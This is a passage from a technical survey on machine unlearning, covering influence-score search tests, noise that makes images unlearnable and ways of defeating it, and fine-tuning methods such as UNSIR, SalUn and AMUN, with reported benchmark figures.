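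Gradient methods also did better in *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026), which tested them on a model with a billion parameters. One task was to find 66 toxic examples among 10,000. On a scale where 1 is perfect, BM25 scored 0.292 and RepSim 0.404. LESS, which compares the directions of LoRA gradients and uses no inverse Hessian, scored 0.659, but DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian, scored 0.152. Another task was to trace counterfactual statements among 5,473 candidates. DataInf did nearly as well as LESS on it, and both beat BM25. These pools are small, and TRAK's collapse shows that results from a small pool can be a poor guide to a search of a whole training set.

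### Checking what the removed text had taught

All of these studies had to assume which texts should be influential. Li and colleagues, for instance, expected the most influential example to come from the query's own class. Sindlinger and colleagues first checked such an assumption by retraining. They chose a grammatical form or a fact, filtered out the sentences that contained it, and trained one model on all the text and another on the rest. If only the first model had learned the form or fact, they took the removed sentences to be the source. They then tested whether influence scores picked out those sentences.

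They used the GPT-2 design, with 125 million parameters for training sets of up to 1.3 billion tokens and 356 million parameters for larger ones. Each grammar test was a pair of sentences, and the model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. The four forms were:

- reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself");
- negative polarity items, which need a negative or similar context ("I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore");
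- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars");
- word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?").

The table shows the percentage of pairs passed first by the model trained on all the text, then by the model trained without the form. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training tokens | Reflexives | Polarity items | "There" quantifiers | Question order |
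|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 58.1 → 61.7 | 34.0 → 18.0 | 91.7 → 68.5 | 21.8 → 12.6 |
| 130 million | 59.6 → 56.9 | 41.0 → 26.0 | 97.1 → 87.5 | 22.0 → 19.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 74.7 → 30.5 | 73.0 → 46.0 | 98.1 → 93.4 | 39.3 → 27.8 |
| 5.6 billion | 75.0 → 49.9 | 86.0 → 54.0 | 98.1 → 91.3 | 58.7 → 44.5 |

Removal lowered accuracy in every case but one. The effect on "there" quantifiers was small in the larger runs, perhaps because the filter missed some of the target sentences. It caught 78% of them in a hand-checked sample.

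For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the model had to rank the right answer first in three phrasings. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned both names in a fact, and also sentences with only one of them if that name was fairly rare. Accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3% for a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and from 18.8% to 15.1% for one trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of freely licensed text. These figures cover only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences.

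The search test used only the items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each item, Sindlinger and colleagues took a sample of about 5 million training sentences and scored each sentence by its influence on the right version minus its influence on the wrong version. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the form. As in TrackStar, none of the scores depended on gradient length. The table gives the percentages for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

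| Form (number of test items) | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives (354) | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Polarity items (33) | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "There" quantifiers (69) | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Question order (191) | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC was the best method for every grammatical form. For facts, TrackStar was slightly better, but no method got above 35% on Common Corpus or 26% on Wikipedia.

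BM25 found reflexives perfectly, since they are a handful of fixed words, and matched K-FAC on question order, but it did worse on the rest. Subtracting the wrong version put it at a disadvantage on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 ended up searching for "France". It improved a lot when it ranked sentences by the correct version alone, but K-FAC needed the subtraction to do well on reflexives and polarity items. A developer who starts from something a model wrote will often have no matching wrong version to subtract.

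More training data did not always make the search easier. Across all the reflexive pairs, including those left out of the table above, K-FAC's top-ten lists contained 7,279 sentences with a reflexive after training on 68 million tokens, but 4,448 after 5.6 billion. The corresponding counts rose from 6,666 to 7,722 for "there" quantifiers, from 3,187 to 4,197 for question order, and from 233 to 310 for polarity items, which had a tenth as many pairs.

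Most of the other sentences that K-FAC ranked highly for grammar were related to the form. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but links a pronoun to the right person. Even the correct hits stayed close to the query's wording. At 5.6 billion tokens, 96% of the reflexive hits contained the same reflexive as the query.

The results for facts were more scattered. In the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten mentioned both names, and 66% mentioned just one. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to the correction for gradient length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short sentence. Other sentences had the right relation but the wrong names, such as "capital of" with another country.

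The study trained each model only once, so part of the difference between the full and filtered models may be due to chance. The filter for question order was also inaccurate, since only 62% of the sentences it flagged in the hand-checked sample had that order.

### Deleting the sentences with the highest scores

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the related text that influence methods retrieve is useful to the model or just similar to the query. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC to score every sentence for 15 grammatical rules. For each rule, they set aside the sentences that directly showed it, deleted the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences among the rest (about 2.5% of the data), and retrained from the same starting parameters. For comparison, they deleted 60,000 random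 sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

Deleting the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 rules in all five models, by an extra 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the sentences chosen for one rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points, and on any other rule by 0.3. Deleting 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 did less harm. So did deleting 60,000 sentences that directly showed the rule, in the five cases where there were enough of them.

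This is good evidence that influence scores can find text that matters for what a small model learns, including text that a keyword search or a grammarian would miss. The test pairs used to measure the damage were different from those used to compute the scores, so the result is not circular. But it applies to large groups of sentences, and only to how they compare with other groups. Dai and colleagues warn that it does not mean the scores predict how large the effect of retraining will be. Effects were generally largest for rules that the models had barely learned, where a small change in the data can easily alter a model's answer.

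The checks took 270 retrained models and about 5,700 hours of GPU time.

### Disagreement between methods

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, internal states, text embeddings or shared words. Rankings of the same 1,000 training texts had little in common across families. Even between plain gradient similarity and the version with an inverse Hessian, the rank correlation was negligible.

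Schoenegger and Roth find more agreement when they test whether one method's scores predict which of two texts another method ranks higher. Within a family, the predictions were mostly over 75% accurate. However, Schoenegger and Roth fit a separate weight for each test example, and the weight can be negative, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would appear to agree perfectly. Unlearning needs the correct sign, because the sign of the score determines whether deleting a text would raise or lower the loss.

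Shortcuts in the computation can matter as much as the choice of method. In a small check, Sindlinger and colleagues tested the low-rank shortcut that Grosse and colleagues had used to search for many queries at once. Its rankings correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from versions that compress the gradients.

### Finding text and predicting its removal

Finding relevant text and predicting the effect of its removal are different problems, especially when many texts contain the same information. If a thousand pages give the population of a town, all of them are relevant, but deleting one changes almost nothing because the model can still learn the number from the other 999. Deleting all of them could make the model lose the number, but adding up their individual influence estimates may greatly understate that effect, as it did for deleted copies of an example in a linear model.

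Unlearning mainly requires predicting how the parameters would have turned out without the removed texts, because a developer who has to delete one person's messages already knows which texts to remove. None of these search tests measured that. The scores from TrackStar, and those that Sindlinger and Dai and their colleagues used, can't be used directly for this prediction because they leave out the length of the training text's gradient.

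A search is useful when the request concerns a fact or a topic and nobody has a list of the texts. But even with a good list, a model can often still give a fact after being fully retrained without the text that states it. The Wikipedia model of Sindlinger and colleagues had learned 659 of the facts in the test. After retraining without the sentences that mentioned both names, the new model still got 398 of them right, or 60%. It may have guessed some answers from related facts, and the filter may have missed some sentences.

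## Noise that stops images from being learned

Requests to delete data usually come after training. Someone who posts photographs online can act earlier by adding noise that is too faint to notice but keeps a classifier from learning much from the images. Researchers call these images unlearnable examples. The technique only protects data that nobody has trained on yet, so it is not unlearning, although surveys classify it under data augmentation.

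### Making the loss small in advance

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced error-minimising noise for this purpose. They assume that the owner can alter the images once, before release, and has no control over the training that follows. If $\ell(x, y, \theta)$ is the loss on image $x$ with label $y$, the noise $\delta_i$ for each image comes from two nested minimisations:

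$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le 8/255} \ell(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i,\, \theta).$$

The inner optimization finds the noise that makes an image easiest for the current network to classify, and the outer optimization trains the network on the noisy images. The limit of 8/255 means that the noise can change each colour value by at most 8 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

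The algorithm alternates between training the network and adjusting the noise. On CIFAR-10, it trains a ResNet-18 for ten steps, then adjusts each image's noise in 20 small steps that lower the loss, cutting back any noise that exceeds the limit. It repeats this cycle until the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy images.

An example that the network already fits well has a loss near zero and a small gradient, so the network learns little from it. With cross-entropy, if the network gives the correct label probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the raw score for that label is $-(1-p)$. Its size is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.001 at $p = 0.999$, and the gradient for every parameter contains factors like this one. In the influence formula, an example with zero gradient has the same first-order effect as a deleted one.

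This argument applies to the network that produced the noise. A new network starts from random parameters, where the noisy images do not yet have a low loss. It first learns to connect the noise with the labels, which is easier than learning what birds and ships look like. The loss is then low, so the pictures themselves have little further effect. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, measured how far the parameters moved during training and found that effective noise kept the movement very small.

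The noise can be separate for each image or shared by a whole class. Shared noise takes less computation, about 10% of an ordinary training run compared with 60% for separate noise, but it is easier to discover because every image in the class contains the same pattern. Even random noise worked to some extent when all images in a class shared it, but a developer could get around it by stopping training early, at about the 15th pass through the data.

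In experiments by Huang and colleagues, error-maximising noise made separately for each image did not prevent learning. Their explanation is that such noise has no consistent connection with the label, so it offers no easier pattern to learn, and that a network learns more from images with a high loss than from images with a low one. However, not all noise of this type fails. In *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) later tested targeted adversarial poisoning, which they also class as error-maximising and which also treats each image separately. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9.10%, about the level of guessing.

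### Classifiers and faces

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images that each had their own error-minimising noise classified 19.93% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.77% after ordinary training. Using the same noise for every image in a class reduced accuracy from 94.95% to 16.42%. The noise also worked on networks other than the one that produced it, although VGG-11, an older design, reached 29.00% accuracy with per-image noise.

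Protecting only some of the images barely affects the finished model. When Huang and colleagues protected 80% of the training set, accuracy was 86.85%. A network trained on the other 20% alone reached 84.30%, so the protected images added only about 2.5 percentage points. This applies the comparison with a retrained model from the start of the report to data that was altered instead of deleted.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a similar result, 92.51% after mixing protected images with an equal number of clean ones, and treats it as a failure of the original noise. It proposes noise that raises the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier for the data. Whether the original noise failed depends on the owner's aim, because someone who only wants their own pictures to contribute nothing does not need the whole model to get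 worse.

In their face-recognition experiment, Huang and colleagues used photographs of 10,575 people and protected the training images of 50 of them with noise made from photographs of 100 other people. The trained network recognised clean photographs of the 50 people only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

The protection was much weaker against face verification, which compares the features of two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. The same network still verified the 50 protected people well, because it had learned from thousands of others how faces differ. Verification failed only when all 10,575 people had protected images, which one person cannot arrange. In that case, the probability that a matching pair scored higher than a non-matching pair fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, where 0.5 is guessing.

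### Adversarial training, and noise designed to survive it

Adversarial training was developed to make classifiers resist small hostile changes to their inputs. Before each update, the training program alters each image, within a set radius, to make its loss as high as possible, then trains on the altered image. This counteracts noise that keeps the loss low. Huang and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on their protected images to 85%.

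In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) tested several radii and proposed a stronger noise, which solves

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \rho_u} \; \max_{\|\delta_i'\|_\infty \le \rho_a} \ell(x_i + \delta_i + \delta_i',\, y_i,\, \theta).$$

Here $\rho_u$ limits the owner's noise $\delta_i$, and $\rho_a$ limits the hostile change $\delta_i'$. The owner now looks for noise that keeps the loss low even after the worst such change. This can work only if $\rho_u$ is larger than $\rho_a$. Otherwise the hostile change can be $-\delta_i$, which restores the clean image, so the worst-case loss can never be lower than the loss on that image. The method also has to average over random crops and flips while making the noise. Without this step, ordinary augmentation removed the protection, and accuracy under adversarial training at radius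 4/255 was 89.41% instead of 48.16%.

The robust noise took 22 hours to produce for CIFAR-10. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Unlearnable Example*, found that adversarial changes helped when training the network that produces the noise, but made the noise worse when used in the noise updates. They replaced the changes in the noise updates with random ones, which reduced the time to 6 hours and improved the protection. The table gives the percentage of clean CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly after adversarial training. The robust and stable noise were made for the same radius that the training used.

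| Training images | No adversarial training | Radius 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66 | 93.74 | 92.37 | 90.90 | 89.51 |
| Error-minimising noise | 13.20 | 22.08 | 71.43 | 87.71 | 88.62 |
| Robust noise | 15.18 | 14.28 | 25.41 | 30.85 | 48.16 |
| Stable noise | 13.0 | 12.16 | 11.49 | 20.91 | 31.92 |

At a radius of 4/255, half the size of the owner's noise, the original protection is almost gone. In the robust and stable rows, the owner is assumed to have guessed the radius correctly. When robust noise was made for a radius of 2/255 but training used 4/255, accuracy reached 75.14%.

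Robust noise can also fail when some of the training images are clean. When Fu and colleagues protected 80% of the images with robust noise and trained at 4/255, accuracy was 88.09%, compared with 79.41% for training on the clean 20% alone. The protected images still provided most of the accuracy gain they would have provided without noise. At 2/255, they did not improve accuracy over the clean images alone.

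Protection also varied with the network. A DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10 images with the stable noise still reached 77.85% accuracy, compared with 83.27% when trained on clean images. The noise gave no protection against a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories.

### Stronger augmentation

The noise and adversarial training both make only small changes to each pixel. *Learning the Unlearnable* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced UEraser, a method that allows larger changes. UEraser makes five randomly altered copies of each image, computes the loss on each, and trains on the copy with the highest loss. The alterations include cloud-shaped changes in brightness and contrast, swapped colour channels, and standard operations such as rotation. They disrupt the noise but usually leave the object recognisable. After 50 passes through the data, UEraser switches to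 one altered copy per image to save time. A faster variant, UEraser-Lite, uses one copy throughout.

The next table compares ways of training on fully protected CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary training on clean images gave 94.78%.

| Training method | Error-minimising noise | Robust noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.24 | 33.12 |
| Images converted to greyscale | 78.05 | 80.78 |
| Adversarial training | 86.24 | 49.17 |
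| UEraser-Lite | 90.78 | 85.49 |
| UEraser | 93.38 | 91.02 |

Choosing the worst of five copies throughout all 300 passes of training raised accuracy on the error-minimising noise to 95.24%, so the protection no longer affected accuracy. Greyscale conversion is in some ways the more striking result, since it takes one line of code and recovers most of the lost accuracy even with the robust noise.

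UEraser also worked when only one class of images was protected, which is closer to the situation of one person in a face collection. When only the trucks were protected, a network trained in the ordinary way recognised 40 of 1,000 clean trucks, while one trained with UEraser recognised 898.

Qin and colleagues then assumed that the owner had full knowledge of UEraser and used its alterations when producing the noise. Accuracy was still between 89% and 93%. Noise three times as strong reduced it to 84.59%, but changes of up to 24 levels are much harder to hide. The study did not test UEraser against the stable noise, which came out later.

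### Pretrained networks

Most of this work trained networks from random parameters, but developers commonly start from a network already trained on other images. Such a network can recognise many objects before it is trained on the noisy images. Qin and colleagues found that a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 66% accuracy on protected CIFAR-10 images, compared with 22% for one trained from random parameters.

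In a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 61.82% accuracy with the original noise and 74.46% with the robust noise, compared with 84.10% on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the original noise made almost no difference, with 55.53% accuracy compared with 55.73% on clean images. The pretrained network's parameters changed about as much on protected images as on clean ones, so the noise no longer kept the gradients small.

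Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, traced the effect largely to the early layers. Accuracy on images with the original noise was 64.93% when the first two of the network's four blocks were frozen at their pretrained values, and 43.15% when the last two were frozen instead. They suggest that early layers trained on natural images pass on natural shapes and filter out patterns that do not resemble them.

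Both studies propose a new noise in response. Li and colleagues' method, BAIT, makes noise for each class that overrides the content of the picture. For example, it adjusts the "ship" noise until a pretrained network classifies a picture of a bird with that noise added as a ship. Fine-tuning on BAIT images left a ResNet-18 with 14.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the tested networks still reached 21% to 28%, well above the 1% expected from guessing.

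### Combining protection with unlearning

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 187 works on unlearnable data and machine unlearning, and retested six kinds of noise. None protected images reliably across datasets and networks. Error-minimising noise, with the same pattern added to every image in a class, limited a ResNet-18 to 13.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On 100 categories of ImageNet, the network reached 47.26% with this noise and 63.42% with clean images. Huang and colleagues had reported 2.70% on a different set of 100 categories, but they let the noise change each pixel value by up to 16 levels instead of 8. Targeted adversarial poisoning protected ImageNet images best, limiting accuracy to 6.38%, but a small image transformer trained on CIFAR-10 images with this noise reached 35.13%.

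They also tested whether the parameters of a network trained on protected images were far from those of a useful network. They took gradient steps from the trained parameters, keeping the total change within a fixed distance. Accuracy on clean images rose substantially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and they conclude that the noise obstructs learning only shallowly. Some of the gain may be new learning, since the gradient steps need labelled images.

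People who discover that a network was trained on their protected photographs may demand the removal of whatever it learned despite the noise. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of removal on a class in which 90% of the images were protected and 10% were clean. They tried an influence update, gradient ascent, and fine-tuning on the remaining data. Each method either removed the protected images less fully than retraining or harmed the rest of the model. Fine-tuning with a poorly chosen learning rate raised accuracy on the clean versions of the protected images, which the noise was supposed to keep the network from learning.

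RegText extends the comparison to text by inserting patterns that a language model can associate with the labels. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model still scored 76% to 88% on three classification tasks after fine-tuning on such text, compared with 89% to 99% after fine-tuning on clean text.

Ideally, an owner would have a guarantee that no training recipe can raise accuracy above some limit. Experiments can show only that the noise works against the recipes tested, and several of the successful recipes above appeared after the noise they defeated. Zhang and colleagues describe a newer approach that proves an upper limit on accuracy for networks whose parameters lie within a specified region. But the proof doesn't ensure that training will end in that region, and a developer who wants to use the images has an incentive to choose a recipe that ends outside it. Anyone who collected photographs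 posted with the 2021 noise can train on them with a later method, and the owner can't update those copies.

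## Fine-tuning on altered data to force forgetting

A developer who has trained a model on unwanted data can fine-tune it on altered data to counteract what it learned. This takes seconds or minutes on small image classifiers and doesn't require a Hessian. None of the methods below comes with a proof for deep networks, so the evidence for them is experimental. That evidence is stronger when researchers compared the result with a model retrained without the forget set than when they only checked that accuracy on that set had dropped.

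### Overwriting a class with noise

UNSIR (Unlearning by Selective Impair and Repair) makes a trained model forget whole classes. Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues designed it in *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* (2021) for a developer who had to delete those classes' images immediately and can't use them even for unlearning. It needs only the trained model and some images from the other classes.

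The algorithm starts by freezing the model's parameters $\theta$ and optimising the pixels of an artificial input $N$. If $y$ is the label of the unwanted class, it solves

$$\min_N \; -\ell(N, y, \theta) + \lambda\|N\|, \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

The first term makes the loss as high as possible, so the model assigns $N$ a very low probability of belonging to the class. The second term keeps the pixel values small. Without it, the model would later associate large pixel values with the class. $N$ is the error-maximising noise mentioned at the start, the reverse of the error-minimising noise in the previous section.

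In the impair step, the model trains for one pass on copies of this noise, labelled as the unwanted class and mixed with retained images. The loss on the noise is very high at first, so its gradients are large, and a high learning rate (0.02 on CIFAR-10) makes the steps even larger. If the class is "airplane", the model learns to give that label to inputs that look nothing like airplanes, which overwrites what it had learned about them. The impair step also harms performance on the other classes, so the repair step trains the model for one more pass on retained images alone, at a learning rate of 0.01.

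On CIFAR-10, Tarun and colleagues used 1,000 images from each retained class. The whole procedure took under four seconds, compared with 617 for retraining. The table shows accuracy after removing one class from two networks. Relearning time is the number of training rounds, each on 500 random training images, that the model needs to regain its original accuracy on the removed class.

| Network | Method | Retained classes (%) | Forgotten class (%) | Relearning time |
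|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Original model | 77.86 | 81.01 | – |
| ResNet-18 | Retraining | 78.32 | 0 | 77 |
| ResNet-18 | Fine-tuning on retained data | 78.11 | 24.55 | 8 |
| ResNet-18 | Gradient ascent | 66.67 | 7.44 | 54 |
| ResNet-18 | UNSIR | 71.06 | 0 | 90 |
| AllCNN | Original model | 82.64 | 91.02 | – |
| AllCNN | Retraining | 85.90 | 0 | over 100 |
| AllCNN | Fine-tuning on retained data | 85.01 | 31.07 | 12 |
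| AllCNN | Gradient ascent | 42.39 | 13.47 | 18 |
| AllCNN | UNSIR | 73.90 | 0 | over 100 |

UNSIR matches retraining on the forgotten class but loses 7 and 12 percentage points of accuracy on the other classes. Tarun and colleagues treat a long relearning time as a sign of thorough erasure. But ResNet-18 took longer to relearn the class after UNSIR than a network that had never seen the class took to learn it. The extra time may just reflect general damage to the network.

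Faces were harder to forget. After UNSIR removed 20 of 100 people from a vision transformer, the model still recognised 26% of their photographs, while a model retrained without them recognised none. When UNSIR removed one person from a ResNet-18, the impair step cut accuracy to 2% on that person and 53% on everyone else. The repair step raised these to 3% and 72.79%. A second cycle of both steps brought accuracy on the removed person down to 0%, but accuracy on everyone else was then 70.86%, compared with 80.42% after retraining.

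*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), a later benchmark, reported a much worse result. It tested 23 unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 with the settings from each original paper. After UNSIR, a ResNet-18 still classified 70.46% of the forgotten class correctly. Before unlearning, this network was 93.24% accurate on test images, compared with about 78% for the one Tarun and colleagues used. One pass on noise may overwrite a class only if the network has learned it poorly, although neither study tested this.

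UNSIR cannot selectively forget scattered individual images, because it generates noise from a class label, which doesn't identify which images to forget. Generating noise for particular images would require access to them. Tarun and colleagues leave such requests out of scope.

### Training on wrong labels

Random relabelling works for individual images as well as whole classes. The developer gives every image in the forget set a random wrong label and fine-tunes the model on these relabelled images, usually together with the retained data.

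Some researchers call this amnesiac unlearning, but MUBox uses that name for a different method, which stores the parameter updates from training and later undoes those from batches that contained the data to be forgotten. That method needed 428 gigabytes of storage, and using it to delete 1,000 random images reduced test accuracy from 93.24% to 69.70%. Undoing an example's own updates also doesn't remove its effects on later updates.

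A picture of a cat that the model must forget looks much like the retained pictures of cats. Relabelling it as a truck therefore conflicts with what the model has already learned about cats, and the retained data still train the model to label similar pictures as cats. The outcome depends on the learning rate and on when the developer stops training.

SalUn (saliency unlearning) relabels the images but updates only some of the weights, to try to limit the damage. It computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set, selects the weights with the largest gradients, and freezes the rest. Li and colleagues compared it with retraining on several kinds of forget set. The table gives the percentage of forgotten images that each model classified correctly, and the percentage that a membership inference attack based on the model's confidence classified as unseen.

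| Forget set | Correct, retrained | Correct, SalUn | Judged unseen, retrained | Judged unseen, SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random images, all classes | 90.10 | 98.60 | 19.00 | 15.00 |
| 1,000 random images, one class | 93.40 | 100 | 13.70 | 99.30 |
| 1,000 images with the highest loss | 67.30 | 75.90 | 54.60 | 91.70 |
| One whole class | 0 | 3.48 | 100 | 100 |

SalUn comes close to matching retraining when forgetting a whole class, and fairly close when forgetting images spread over all classes. The second row is worrying because SalUn still labels every forgotten image correctly, but the attack judges 99.30% of them unseen, compared with 13.70% after retraining. The wrong labels have evidently changed the model's confidence on these images far more than leaving the images out of training would have. Li and colleagues expect effective unlearning to produce a high figure here, but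 SalUn overshoots the retrained model's figure, which could help an observer work out which images somebody had asked to delete.

*Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* makes the related criticism that fine-tuning on wrong labels teaches the model false information and makes it forget too much. It proposes inserting content from retained images into the images to be forgotten when changing their labels, so that each new label matches something in the image.

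### Altering the retained images

Another option is to alter the retained images instead of the forgotten ones. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Machine Unlearning with Data Augmentation*, took this approach after seeing gradient ascent fail abruptly, with test accuracy collapsing after about 100 steps in one run. They suggest that such methods damage features the task depends on. If a network that classifies faces as male or female has to forget a photograph of a man, pushing other images of men away from that photograph may push them towards "female".

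Their method, guided loss-increasing, takes a retained image $x$ with label $y$ and a forgotten image $x'$, and looks for noise $\eta$ that solves

$$\max_\eta \; d\big(F(x+\eta),\, F(x')\big) - \ell(x+\eta,\, y,\, \theta).$$

$F$ is the network's output before it is converted to probabilities, and $d$ is the ordinary distance between two such outputs. The first term moves the altered image away from the forgotten one. The second term, the guidance, keeps the altered image recognisable as its own class, and its weight increases gradually. The model then trains on $x+\eta$ with the correct label $y$.

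Choi and colleagues tested the method on face photographs, with 15% of the training data as the set to forget. They also adapted UNSIR to individual images by making noise whose features lie far from those of the photographs to be forgotten. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 that sorts faces into eight age groups. The last column shows how far the accuracy of a membership inference attack was from 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

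| Model | Test accuracy (%) | Attack's distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.5 | 21.4 |
| Retrained | 48.8 | 4.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 40.5 | 4.9 |
| Adapted UNSIR | 59.3 | 19.9 |
| Loss-increasing without guidance | 52.3 | 4.5 |
| Guided loss-increasing | 56.9 | 3.1 |

The guidance term added 4.6 points of test accuracy without helping the attacker, while the adapted UNSIR hardly changed the model at all.

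Choi and colleagues include a retrained model in their comparison, but their overall score is based on test accuracy and resistance to attack, not on closeness to that model. Guided loss-increasing scores 0.754, higher than retraining at 0.700. They recognise that beating the retrained model makes little sense, and propose comparing the whole distribution of losses on forgotten and unseen faces. On that measure, where 0 means identical distributions, retraining scores 0.063, guided loss-increasing 0.110 and the original model 0.656.

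The unlearned model's 8-point lead in test accuracy over the retrained model is also ambiguous. That model may still be benefiting from the data of the people it was supposed to forget, or the retraining may have gone badly, since an 11-point drop is large for deleting 15% of the data.

*Adversarial Mixup Unlearning* (2025) builds on mixup, a form of data augmentation that blends training examples. It generates blended images meant to expose failures of unlearning, and trains on them together with real data so that the model forgets the unwanted material but retains the rest.

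### Training on the nearest mistake

AMUN (Adversarial Machine Unlearning; Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) also trains the model on wrong labels, but only on labels that the model already gives. It is designed to make the model behave like a retrained one on randomly chosen images that it must forget, which means lowering its confidence on them without causing many errors.

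For each image to be forgotten, AMUN searches for a small change that makes the model give a wrong answer. It starts with a small limit on the size of the change and doubles the limit until the search succeeds. The result is an adversarial example, which looks almost identical to the original but which the model labels, say, "dog" instead of "cat". AMUN then fine-tunes the model on the retained images, the images to be forgotten with their true labels, and the adversarial examples with the model's wrong answers as labels. If the retained images are unavailable, it uses only the last two sets.

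The fine-tuning data includes the images that the model should forget, along with a close neighbour of each that has a different label. The model has to fit a boundary between each image and its neighbour, which makes it less confident on both sides. When the forget set is very large, leaving out the forgotten images works slightly better.

AMUN disturbs the model less than random relabelling does because the adversarial label agrees with what the model already predicts. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 on the adversarial picture, the cross-entropy loss for that label is 0.5, and the derivative with respect to the label's raw score has size 0.4. If random relabelling assigns the label "truck" to the original cat picture, and the model gives "truck" a probability of 0.0001, the loss is 9.2 and the derivative has size almost 1. The adversarial example is also much closer to its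 original than any two training images are to each other, so the decision boundary changes only locally.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the adversarial image, its label, or both. They tried the original image with the adversarial label, the original image with another wrong label, the adversarial image with another wrong label, and a random point at the same distance with the adversarial label. All four substitutes reduced test accuracy more than the adversarial examples did, especially when the fine-tuning data included no correctly labelled images. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned only on adversarial examples stayed fairly accurate, even though every label was wrong.

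They also prove a bound for one deleted example $(x, y)$ and its adversarial version $(x', y')$ at distance $\delta$. Let $\theta_o$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta'$ be the parameters of the original model, the retrained model and the model after one AMUN step. Then

$$\|\theta' - \theta_u\|^2 \le \|\theta_o - \theta_u\|^2 + \frac{2}{\beta}(L\delta - C),$$

where $L$ limits how fast the model's output can change with its input, and $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient can change with the parameters. The step is certain to bring the model closer to the retrained one if $C$ is larger than $L\delta$. $C$ is large when the adversarial example raises the loss for the true label a lot, when it also fools the retrained model, and when fine-tuning stops before the model fits the wrong label too closely. The proof assumes a convex loss, so for a ResNet it only suggests what should matter.

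The main experiments used a ResNet-18 and a random 10% of CIFAR-10 as the data to forget, with 27 runs per method. The attack was RMIA, one of the strongest available. Its score is the probability that it rates a forgotten image as more likely than a test image to be training data, so 50% is equivalent to guessing. The average gap is the mean difference from a retrained model over four measures: the attack score and the accuracy on the forgotten, retained and test images.

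| Method | Forgotten (%) | Test (%) | Attack score (%) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.49 | 94.33 | 50.00 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 95.16 | 92.21 | 52.08 | 2.06 |
| Random relabelling | 95.54 | 92.17 | 51.33 | 1.74 |
| SalUn | 96.25 | 93.06 | 50.88 | 1.44 |
| AMUN | 95.45 | 93.45 | 50.18 | 0.62 |
| Random relabelling, no retained data | 100 | 94.45 | 61.85 | 4.31 |
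| SalUn, no retained data | 100 | 94.47 | 61.09 | 4.11 |
| AMUN, no retained data | 94.28 | 91.67 | 52.24 | 1.94 |

When AMUN uses the retained data, RMIA does no better than guessing. Without that data, RMIA does slightly better than guessing, and test accuracy is nearly three points lower than after retraining. Random relabelling and SalUn hardly work without retained data. Their attack scores of 61% to 62% are close to the 64.17% that RMIA reaches when it separates a retrained model's own training images from test images. Settings strong enough to make these methods forget would probably have ruined the classifier, as gradient ascent did in the same test, leaving accuracy at about 5%.

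AMUN also gave the best results when the researchers deleted 2% of the data five times in a row, which is closer to how requests arrive in practice. But its lead over SalUn is uncertain, because Wu and colleagues later used a different attack statistic and measured a larger average gap for AMUN (3.92) than for SalUn (2.30).

### Ordinary augmentation during unlearning

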